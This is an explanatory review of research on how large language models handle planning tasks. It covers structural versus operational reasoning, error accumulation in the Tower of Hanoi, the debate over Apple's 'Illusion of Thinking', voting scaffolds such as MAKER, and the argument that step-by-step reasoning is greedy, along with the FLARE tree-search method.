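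The analysis produces two unnamed sets of numbers, which Huang and colleagues labelled after seeing the results. They call one ability operational reasoning, which means judging whether an action is possible and what it does. Applicability, progression, validation and next action were difficult mainly on this ability. They call the other structural enumeration, which means reasoning about everything that could happen. Reachability, action reachability and landmarks were difficult mainly on that one, and justification was easy on both. The labels agree with descriptions of each question type's demands that the researchers wrote before fitting any model, but with only eight question types, other names might also fit.

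### What size and written reasoning improve

Operational ability rose steeply with model size, but structural ability hardly changed. In a regression, a one-unit increase in log model size was associated with a gain of 4.34 in operational ability and 0.07 in structural ability. Chain of thought was associated with a gain of 1.81 in operational ability and a loss of 0.39 in structural ability. Structural ability was 1.19 lower with the scratchpad than with direct answers, even though the scratchpad was meant to help with the systematic exploration that structural questions need. For seven of the eight models that could use the scratchpad properly, it gave no better overall accuracy than chain of thought.

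Large models still do better on structural questions. The models averaged 29% on reachability and 25% on landmarks, while Qwen3.5-27B with chain of thought scored 57% and 54%. Under the product formula, a structural question also requires some operational ability, so better operational reasoning can account for most of that difference. The finding that structural ability "barely moves" therefore depends on how the analysis divides the difference between the two abilities.

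Action reachability was also so hard that models averaged 3% accuracy, which leaves little room to detect differences between them.

"Enumeration" may not be the right name for every failure. In a problem about planes and trucks, a model had to name an action that could never become possible, and it chose a flight between two airports that the plane could have made immediately. The model correctly applied the rule that planes need airports at both ends, but it inferred which places were airports from the plane's location instead of using the list in the problem. It wrote a reminder to check for other airports but never did. This looks more like careless reading than an inability to explore possibilities.

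### Supplying the enumeration

To find out where structural reasoning breaks down, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B different kinds of help. In one condition, the model received a complete list of reachable facts or actions, computed by a planning program. In another, it had to write its own Python program to enumerate the possibilities, and a computer ran it. In a third, the model repeatedly analysed its failures and tried again.

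| Question type | Chain of thought | Given the full list | Wrote its own program | Failure-analysis loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 56.9% | 70.0% | 35.4% | 63.1% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 52.3% | 22.3% | 65.4% |
| Action reachability | 6.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Applicability | 39.2% | 43.8% | 27.7% | 46.9% |
| Progression | 76.2% | 74.6% | 13.1% | 82.3% |
| Validation | 93.1% | 94.6% | 55.4% | 96.2% |

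On reachability, the model made good use of a list it could not reliably produce. Altering the list to support a wrong answer cut accuracy by about 23 percentage points, while irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. An incomplete list lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%, presumably because the model treated missing facts as unreachable. Gemma-4-12B gained about as much from the full list.

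The self-written programs mostly failed because they described or explored the problem wrongly. When a program enumerated the possibilities correctly, which happened on 325 of the 1,040 questions, the final answer was always right.

The other rows weaken the case for a separate structural ability. The full list didn't help with landmarks. Writing a program hurt progression most, lowering accuracy from 76% to 13%, even though the question concerns a single action and needs no enumeration. The model seems to have been bad at turning these problems into code in general. The failure-analysis loop raised the estimates of both abilities, so structural reasoning does respond to some general-purpose help.

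The form of the question also made a large difference. With chain of thought, models averaged 77% on reachability when they only had to say yes or no, and 29% when they had to produce the answer. Guessing explains part of this gap, since a coin toss would get half of the yes-or-no questions right. But it can't explain all of it, because on action reachability models picked the impossible action from four options 69% of the time and could hardly ever produce one themselves.

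### Signs of the answer inside the network

Huang and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time, while the models' own verdicts on the same answers were right 50% of the time. In 32% of all cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong.

The gap was clearest for progression, where the probes reached 88% accuracy. Their accuracy was 71% on reachability and only about 58% on landmarks and action reachability, so a better prompt had less to bring out on those last two tasks. But as with the rhyme probes, the model may not be able to use what the probe finds, and the probe has the advantage of being trained on correct answers. The poor results on landmarks might also mean that the model holds the information in a form too complicated for a linear probe.

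### Do stronger models have the same weakness?

Huang and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models. The closest results on the same questions come from Kokel and colleagues, who included o1-preview. On reachability, o1-preview scored 66%, compared with 32% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. The scores were 56% and 29% on landmarks, and 89% and 78% on progression. The gains were largest on the structural questions, though the two models also differ in other ways.

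Some of these scores partly measure other things. On validation, o1-preview scored only 26%, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by one, so it may often have found the faulty action and miscounted its position. Most models could write no more than 1,000 tokens, which is very little for a reasoning model.

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) is a different test that includes much newer models. It uses Petri nets, which are diagrams in which counters sit in places and each move removes some counters and adds others. Engineers use them to analyse factories and computer networks. The questions include how many arrangements of counters can arise within a given number of moves, whether a particular move can ever happen, and whether the system can get stuck. Most of these questions are close to structural enumeration as the Monash group defines it.

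| Model and reasoning effort | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 96.4% | 90.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 82.7% | 52.5% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 92.7% | 83.8% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, high | 38.4% | 26.1% | 25.8% |

Random guessing would score about 25%, so Gemma 4 31B does little better than chance on the medium and hard problems. This is expected from the Monash study, whose biggest models were slightly smaller. The leading models do clearly better than chance on these problems, and more reasoning greatly improves GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the hard ones.

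Koussios and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort 2,960 wrong answers by the first mistake in the reasoning. As reasoning effort increased, mistakes in carrying out single moves stayed about as common, while failures to explore enough possibilities or to draw the right general conclusion became rarer. This is almost the reverse of what the Monash group found in smaller models. It suggests that the structural plateau depends on a model's size or training and is not a fixed limit of language models.

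PetriBench gives some evidence for separate abilities. A single factor accounted for 91.7% of the differences between models on the easy problems and 78.9% on the hard ones, so models' strengths diverge as the problems get harder. Still, a model that was good at one kind of question was usually good at the others.

### Finding one plan and knowing them all

Even a model with weak structural ability could write long valid plans, because a valid plan is one path to the goal and writing it requires no knowledge of the other paths. Determining that a fact is unreachable or that a landmark is unavoidable requires knowing something about every path.

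*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) found a large gap between solving planning problems and recognising unsolvable ones. The best system solved 78% of the solvable problems when it could write out a whole plan. Across the experiments, systems recognised an unsolvable problem less than 10% of the time, though they almost never gave up on a solvable one. The models included older ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the figures don't describe the most capable current models.

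The results on the competition tasks fit this account. The Blocksworld recipe that Corrêa and colleagues saw in Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning requires hundreds of correct local steps, which is operational reasoning, but almost no knowledge of what else could have happened. Sokoban, where Gemini did much worse, also requires a solver to recognise which pushes would make the goal unreachable.

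## Tower of Hanoi: long solutions and accumulated errors

Even with a method for solving Blocksworld, a model can make mistakes in tracking the blocks' positions over hundreds of actions. The Tower of Hanoi shows this kind of failure more clearly because the standard method determines every move and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes. All the disks start on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to get the whole stack onto peg C. Each move transfers the top disk of one peg to another peg, and no disk may ever rest on a smaller one.

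### A recipe without choices

The standard solution is recursive, which means that it solves the puzzle by way of smaller versions of the same puzzle. To move n disks from A to C, the solver first moves the top n − 1 disks to B, then moves the largest disk to C, and finally moves the n − 1 disks from B onto it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2·M(n − 1) + 1, and M(1) = 1,

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2ⁿ − 1. No solution is shorter, because the largest disk can't move until all the others are together on the spare peg. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

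A solver can find every move without keeping track of the smaller puzzles. The smallest disk makes every odd-numbered move and always goes around the pegs in the same direction, which depends on whether n is odd or even. Each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk in place. With three disks, the smallest goes from A to C, then to B, back to A and to C again, and the other two disks make the three moves in between. A solver that knows this rule has no choices to make, so the only difficulty is carrying out the moves correctly.

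### How small errors add up

Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability p. If errors are independent and the model never repairs one, its chance of completing m moves is

P = pᵐ.

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) | 13 disks (8,191) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 0.03% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 44% |

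These three models would score almost the same on a test of single moves, but with ten disks one nearly always fails and another nearly always succeeds. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for length instead. The number of steps a model can complete with probability s is about ln s / ln p, where p is its accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of completing every step, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

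Self-correction also improves a model's chance of solving the puzzle. If a model with 99% per-move accuracy notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective accuracy is 99.9%, and its chance of success with ten disks rises from almost nothing to 36%. A model can always use extra moves to undo a legal move in the wrong direction, but it has to catch an illegal move while it is still reasoning, because it can't undo one in a finished answer.

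Errors on different moves may not be independent. One mistake may make later ones more likely, or the mistakes may all fall on a few difficult moves that the model gets wrong every time.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to argue, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, that reasoning models have a more fundamental limit. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had no tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

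The other puzzles included Blocksworld, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line have to change sides by sliding or jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or outperformed the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks.

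The models also reasoned at greater length as the puzzle grew, but their reasoning became shorter as they approached the point of collapse, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that reasoning models can't make good use of more computation on harder problems.

Finally, the researchers put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less work than inventing one. But the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before.

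### Output limits and impossible crossings

Critics soon replied that the tests themselves caused some of these failures. Lawsen (2025) estimated in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks. Some models also wrote that they would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) made a similar estimate in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* and noted that the reasoning before the answer counts toward the same limit.

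Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version. But the token limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where all 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 with eight disks and within the first hundred or so with ten. A model that had only cut its answer short would have left a correct but unfinished list. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the token limit and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have.

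The decline in token use may be specific to these models and puzzles. Bohnet and colleagues did not see it in Gemini 3 Pro's successful Blocksworld plans, and a later study of Sokoban corridors did not find it even on problems that models got wrong.

Lawsen's other main objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, yet the graders had marked the models as failing these puzzles. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The unsolvable puzzles don't account for all the failures, because the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and three pairs can cross in 11 trips. Khan and colleagues saw a similar failure when they gave o4-mini, without tools, five pairs and a boat for three. In some attempts, it declared solvable puzzles logically impossible.

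River Crossing also shows that length is only part of the difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but went wrong by the fourth crossing in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained few large River Crossing puzzles. The puzzle also has no simple rule, like the one for the disks, for deciding who crosses and who brings the boat back.

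### Knowing the recipe and following it

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one does not test reasoning. Even so, a model that can write the program has the algorithm available in some form, so its difficulty must lie in carrying out the steps.

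This makes the result with the supplied algorithm less surprising. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models had followed the right plan for many moves before they failed, so the prompt gave them a plan they already had. To answer this objection, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied tries each possible move and backtracks at dead ends. A model following it still had to search for the solution, so the test did not isolate execution.

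Khan and colleagues let models write and run Python on a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o ran a program based on a faulty strategy and presented the invalid result as a solution. The reasoning model o4-mini also began with a faulty strategy, but it found the mistake through its own simulation, switched to a different strategy and solved the puzzle. The computer handled the execution and most of the state tracking, but the model still had to choose a strategy and decide whether to abandon it.

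### Why accuracy can drop suddenly

Apple's Hanoi results don't fit the simple formula, which assumes a constant error rate per move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning solved almost every puzzle with five disks and almost none with eight. At a constant error rate that gave it a 5% chance of completing the 255 moves for eight disks, it would have completed the 31 moves for five disks only 69% of the time.

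Some researchers see such a steep drop as evidence that a model isn't really reasoning. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that a model following an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one relying on pattern matching should fail abruptly.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that requires no failure of reasoning. A transformer uses attention to pick out the relevant earlier tokens, and does so slightly inaccurately. In a long list of similar tokens, such as disk numbers, these inaccuracies can push in the same direction and add up. The model still writes the right token until their total crosses a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the length of the task, c, and two numbers fitted to the data: a noise rate r, and the number q of independent directions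 in which an error can go. For q = 2, the formula reduces to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²)).

If r is set so that a model has a 5% chance of completing 255 moves, its chance of completing 31 moves is 97%. Smoothly accumulating noise can therefore produce a drop in accuracy very like the collapse Apple reported.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. In one task, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had to write the first c moves of the ten-disk puzzle. The prompt explained how to find the disk for each move from the move's number in binary. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary; the last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as it had in Apple's test, and the formula fitted the results.

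A good fit with two adjustable numbers doesn't prove that attention is the cause. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked again when the prompt dictated the method, so the model may have been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. A similar change of method could explain why, in Apple's data, Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

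### A million moves without an error

If most errors are random, a system can remove them by asking more than once. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a scaffold called MAKER that calls a model separately for every move. Each call receives the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns one move and the resulting position. The program repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

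1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, about one move in a million goes wrong. The chance of a perfect run with ten disks rises from 0.003% to 99.9%.

MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without trained reasoning, to complete all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks without an error. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than about 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong and tended to repeat the same mistakes. The result shows how reliable a system can become when the plan is known and software stores the position. It doesn't test whether the model can make a plan, since every prompt included the strategy.

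Voting fails when a model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the move right. If it gets a move right only 40% of the time and all its wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of choosing the right move to 23%. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such moves in Checker Jumping, even with the optimal strategy in the prompt. Most moves had almost no errors, but on a few, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. The difficult moves mostly differed between models. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any move with up to 12 disks, which helps explain why MAKER worked there.

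Their remedy was to look ahead when votes on a move disagree. The model writes out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and also from the one before it, and the program takes a vote among these longer sequences. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few steps later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With this method, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers on each side, which take 323 moves. The model already has a plan here, so it needs lookahead only to check that it is following the plan correctly.

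### Execution without planning

Sinha and colleagues isolated execution with a task that involves no puzzle. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The model only has to carry out the steps, because it is given both the plan, in the form of the words, and the knowledge it needs, in the dictionary.

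Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B handled the first word almost perfectly, but the chance that it had made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on each turn also declined. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones. Large models did almost perfectly on turn 100 if all the previous answers were correct, and got worse as the share of wrong answers increased. They call this effect self-conditioning. It may occur because models are trained to continue text, including any pattern of mistakes in their own earlier answers.

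Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They seemed to work out each turn without referring to their previous answers. This protection may not extend to mistakes within a single chain of thought, since Shojaee and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet settle on an early wrong solution in many of its failed attempts.

Reasoning also increased the number of words a model could handle in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 handled at most six, while R1 handled over 100. In September 2025, GPT-5 led with 2,176 words at 80% accuracy or better, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about 99.99% accuracy per word. But a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, while each Hanoi move depends on the position left by the previous move.

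### Counting squares in a corridor

A Sokoban corridor leaves a model almost no choice of moves but still requires it to track where things are. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) puts a player at one end of a corridor, a goal at the other and a box in between. The solution is to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal, so the model only has to work out how many moves that takes.

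DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS 120B got noticeably worse once the solution took more than about 25 moves, and failed almost completely in long corridors. The evidence suggests that the models mainly had trouble counting, though Monti and colleagues describe the problem as a limit on planning ahead. The map is a row of nearly identical characters, and the models often chose the correct direction but miscounted the squares. In long corridors, they also tended to repeat the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

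The researchers then had GPT-5 mini translate each map into PDDL for a classical planner to solve. The model no longer had to search for a plan or execute it, but accuracy improved only modestly. The planner nearly always found a valid plan, though often for a corridor of the wrong length, because the model had miscounted when it described the map. The test thus isolates getting the starting position right, an early part of state tracking.

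### Choosing from a list of legal moves

The 8-puzzle tests the ability to choose moves more than Hanoi does. Eight numbered tiles and one gap fill a 3×3 grid, and the solver slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. There is no recipe as short and simple as Hanoi's for solving a random puzzle, but no puzzle needs more than 31 moves. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on 50 puzzles without tools. GPT-5 did best, solving 30% with reasoning and worked examples of a simple search in the prompt. It solved 68% when allowed up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid position and including feedback and the length of the shortest solution.

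Many failures came from illegal moves, so the researchers next had a program give the model the current board, all the legal moves and the previous move at every turn. The model chose a move, and the program updated the board. No model solved any puzzle. Every GPT-5 attempt ended when the model returned to an earlier position. GPT-5 mini more often used up its 50 moves, and its roughly 47 legal moves per puzzle brought the tiles only about six steps closer to their places.

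Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models are poor at planning even when they don't have to track the state. Their setup does isolate the choice of the next move, but it also made the model choose again at each turn without a record of its earlier route, and the model could not check the board against positions from more than one move ago. GPT-5 had solved up to 30% of the puzzles when it could work out a whole route and write it down. If the list of legal moves had only made the task easier, its score should not have fallen to zero in the new setup. The result is good evidence that GPT-5's separate choices didn't form a plan, but weaker evidence that it couldn't make one in a single chain of thought.

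### Newer models

These tests predate GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of late 2026, so their failure points don't show the limits of current models. In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues tested models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy still fell sharply, often by more than 50 percentage points, once puzzles passed a certain size. But frontier models have written valid plans of several hundred steps in the planning-competition domains, far beyond the length at which the models Apple tested failed.

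Astra's score on the related Tower of London is little evidence about long solutions, since those problems take only a few moves.

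## Path-finding: the argument that step-by-step reasoning is not planning

A model that knows the rule for solving the Tower of Hanoi fails only by misapplying it, but in other tasks a model can carry out every step correctly and still fail, because the steps that look best don't lead to the goal. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why language models do badly on long tasks. They describe step-by-step reasoning as a greedy way of choosing actions, and argue that better reasoning about each step cannot turn it into planning.

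### A trap with two actions

Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions. Action A scores 5 now and 0 later, and action B scores 3 now and 10 later. A greedy agent compares 5 with 3, takes A, and ends up with 5 points instead of 13.

Beam search is a common way to reduce this risk. A program keeps a fixed number of partial paths, called the beam width. It extends each path by one step, ranks the results by their total score so far, and drops all but the best few. With a width of two, the program keeps both A and B, and after the next step B is ahead by 13 to 5. But if there are eight actions like A, a beam of width eight fills up with them and drops B before the program reaches the 10 points. An agent with two steps of lookahead adds up both scores for every action before choosing, so it takes B however many actions like A there are.

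### Three propositions

Wang and colleagues use the standard parts of a planning problem. The agent is in a state s and takes an action a, which leads with certainty to the state T(s, a) and earns a reward. The return R of a path is the sum of its rewards over H steps. The agent also has a step-wise score û(s, a) for how good an action looks, and the greedy policy takes the action with the highest score:

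π(s) = argmaxₐ û(s, a).

They treat ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning as a policy of this kind, in which the score might be how plausible the next step seems.

Their first proposition is that a greedy policy can fall arbitrarily far short of the best policy. For any score that ranks action a above action b in some state, any H of at least 2, and any amount M, there is an environment in which the greedy policy earns R = 0 and the best policy earns at least M. The proof uses a two-move example in which a leads to a state where the next move earns nothing, and b leads to one where it earns M.

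The second proposition extends this to beam search, which ranks partial paths by their accumulated scores, Sₜ = û(s₀, a₀) + … + û(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). For any beam width B, Wang and colleagues construct an environment with one good action that scores 0 and B + 1 decoys that each score 1. The decoys fill the beam, so the search drops the good action after the first step.

According to the third proposition, in some environments every policy that relies on such scores receives no reward, while a policy that simulates the consequences of each action, even to a depth of k = 1, receives the maximum possible reward.

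### Two details in the proofs

In these proofs, the lookahead policy has information that the greedy policy lacks. Both first moves earn a true reward of zero. The lookahead policy can simulate the next move with the true transition function and add up the true rewards, which total 0 for one first move and M for the other. The greedy policy has only the score û, and nothing connects û to the rewards. Wang and colleagues also choose the environment based on the score, placing the reward behind whichever action û ranks lower.

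The case against greedy choice withstands this objection, because 5 and 3 are true rewards in the numerical trap and a greedy agent still chooses wrongly. The result for beam search depends more heavily on the missing information. In that proof, all scores after the first step are 0 and the ranking ignores the reward M, so even a beam wide enough to keep every path would rank a decoy above the good path, by 1 to 0. The proposition therefore shows that beam search with a misleading score can fail at any width. A sufficiently wide beam that ranked paths by their true rewards would find the good one. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a performance guarantee for a beam-search-type method, which is compatible with the proposition because the proposition concerns the worst case.

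The other detail is that Wang and colleagues use "one-step lookahead" in two ways. One appendix defines lookahead of depth k as the sum of k rewards, starting with the reward for the action itself. With k = 1, this is only the immediate reward, which is how they first define the greedy policy. In the proof of the third proposition, a policy with this lookahead would find a tie at zero, break it with û, and choose wrongly. The proof instead adds up two rewards with k = 1, so its policy looks one step beyond the action. In the experiments, the same two rewards correspond to k = 2.

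This inconsistency doesn't invalidate the result, but the winning policy looks exactly far enough ahead to reach the reward. If the reward came one step later, it would fail as well. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. In the worst case, a policy that adds up k rewards falls short of the best return by at least

R_max × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋,

where R_max is the largest possible reward for one step and the brackets mean rounding down. In a task with 13 steps, looking two steps ahead can miss four such rewards, and looking five steps ahead can miss two. The difference between greedy choice and lookahead is thus partly a matter of degree.

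### Walking through a knowledge graph

Wang and colleagues tested the argument on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, places and things. To answer a question, an agent starts at an item named in the question and follows links until it reaches the answer. Most questions in the WebQSP dataset need one or two links, and those in the CWQ dataset typically need two to four. For each question, the agent received part of the graph containing at least one valid route, so no failure could be due to missing facts.

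Llama 3.1 8B was tested with three strategies. The single-step strategy always took the link with the best local score. Beam search kept eight partial paths. Lookahead simulated two steps for each possible link, choosing the second step greedily. Accuracy fell as the required route got longer, but most slowly with lookahead.

Wang and colleagues also looked for traps at the first step. They counted a link as a trap if it was among the best by local score but made the answer unreachable or much further away than another link did. Suppose a question asks which languages people speak in the country where a certain singer was born. A link from the singer to "languages spoken" looks more relevant than one to "place of birth", but it may lead to the wrong languages, while "place of birth" leads to the country. The table gives averages over CWQ, WebQSP and a third dataset, GrailQA.

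| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% |

Beam search took traps more often than the single-step strategy, yet it answered more questions correctly on all three datasets. Accuracy therefore depends on more than avoiding traps at the first step.

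In another test, Wang and colleagues forced the first action. All three strategies performed equally well when they had to start with a correct link, and all failed when they had to start with a trap. The paper describes these results without giving scores. Some of the failures were unavoidable, because some traps cut off every route to the answer. The result with the correct first link is more informative, since it suggests that the strategies differ mainly in their first choice. But many of these questions leave only one or two links to follow after that choice.

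### FLARE and Monte Carlo tree search

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning requires three things: simulating the future, passing the results back to earlier choices, and committing to only one action at a time. Their remedy, FLARE, does all three with Monte Carlo tree search. Each round of the search has four stages:

1. In selection, the program starts at the current state and follows the most promising actions down the tree.
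2. In expansion, it reaches a state it has not yet explored and adds up to eight actions that a language model proposes.
3. In simulation, it estimates how the path would turn out. FLARE looks up to three steps ahead and has a language model score the path by comparing it with others.
4. In backup, it uses that score to update the value of every action on the path.

Selection has to balance actions that have done well against actions the program has hardly tried. FLARE chooses the action with the highest value of

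Q(s, a) + c·√(ln N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)).

Here Q(s, a) is the average score of the simulations that took action a in state s, N(s, a) is the number of those simulations, N(s) is the number of simulations that passed through s, and c = 1.4. Suppose that after ten simulations, A has an average of 0.6 from seven tries and B has an average of 0.5 from three. The formula gives 1.35 for A and 1.56 for B, so the next simulation tries B even though A has the higher average.

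After 16 rounds, the agent takes the action with the highest average and starts a new search from the state it reaches. This is called receding-horizon planning, and it limits the damage from a bad estimate because the agent can change the rest of its plan after every step.

FLARE chose a trap at the first step in 17.8% of cases and reached the answer after an error in 29.7%, both better than simple lookahead. It also had the highest accuracy on every dataset. These averages cover four models, the largest of them GPT-4o, each in two existing systems for walking through graphs.

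| Strategy | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE outperformed GPT-4o with the single-step strategy in five of six comparisons and trailed it by 0.1 points in the sixth. FLARE also did better than beam search and simple lookahead with the same number of tokens. When it failed, it usually went in circles or stopped too early, and starting down a bad path was no longer the main cause.

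Part of FLARE's lead over simple lookahead may come from how it scores paths. Simple lookahead adds up the scores of individual steps, while FLARE uses a language model to evaluate each path as a whole. That evaluation is itself reasoning, and the search depends on its quality.

### Is a chain of thought greedy?

The single-step strategy in these experiments is greedy by design, because a program always takes the link with the highest local score. The results show that such a program does badly, but not that a model would make the same choices if it could write about the graph at length before taking the first link. The main tests also included no off-the-shelf reasoning models.

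The proofs have a similar gap. They assume that an action can't be undone, as when a van drives to the wrong end of the road. But writing "go to the school first" doesn't move the van. A model can work out in writing how long the complete school-first and mill-first routes take, compare them, and only then send the van to the mill.

One might reply that the model still chooses its text one token at a time. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, calls this way of generating text "inherently myopic". But the probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it:

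P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Even a model that always wrote the best possible route would fit this formula, so writing one token at a time doesn't make a model short-sighted. That depends on whether its probabilities take later words into account, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's planned rhymes show that they can.

Transformers can also learn to write out a search that backtracks. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained very small models, with 17 and 38 million parameters, on records of a program's depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before going back to try another. The tasks were sudoku and CountDown, a game of combining four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers compared these models with others that had learned only from correct solutions and could make many separate attempts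 with the same amount of computation. The backtracking models did better at sudoku but worse at CountDown, where they had copied the program's inefficient way of searching. Reinforcement learning then improved the backtracking models considerably.

None of this shows how far ahead large models look when they write freely, and *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) finds that their written search is shallower than that of skilled people. Still, "greedy" does not describe a process that can compare alternatives and backtrack.

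The description fits better when a model has to act after each short stretch of reasoning. GPT-5 solved some 8-puzzles when it could work out the whole route, but none when it had to choose each move separately. In *LLM-WikiRace* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026), models had to get from one Wikipedia article to another by choosing one link at a time. On hard tasks, even leading models had trouble changing their plans and avoiding loops, although they knew enough about the world to find a route.

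### A score that already includes the future

A greedy policy can be perfect if its score is good enough. The propositions put no conditions on û, so it might reflect only how an action looks at the moment. But suppose an agent has learned the long-run value of each action:

Q*(s, a) = reward for a + the best total obtainable afterwards.

In the numerical trap, the values are 5 + 0 = 5 for A and 3 + 10 = 13 for B. The agent picks the option with the higher value without simulating anything. Reinforcement learning can produce such values by passing rewards back to earlier choices during training, as in the textbook maze.

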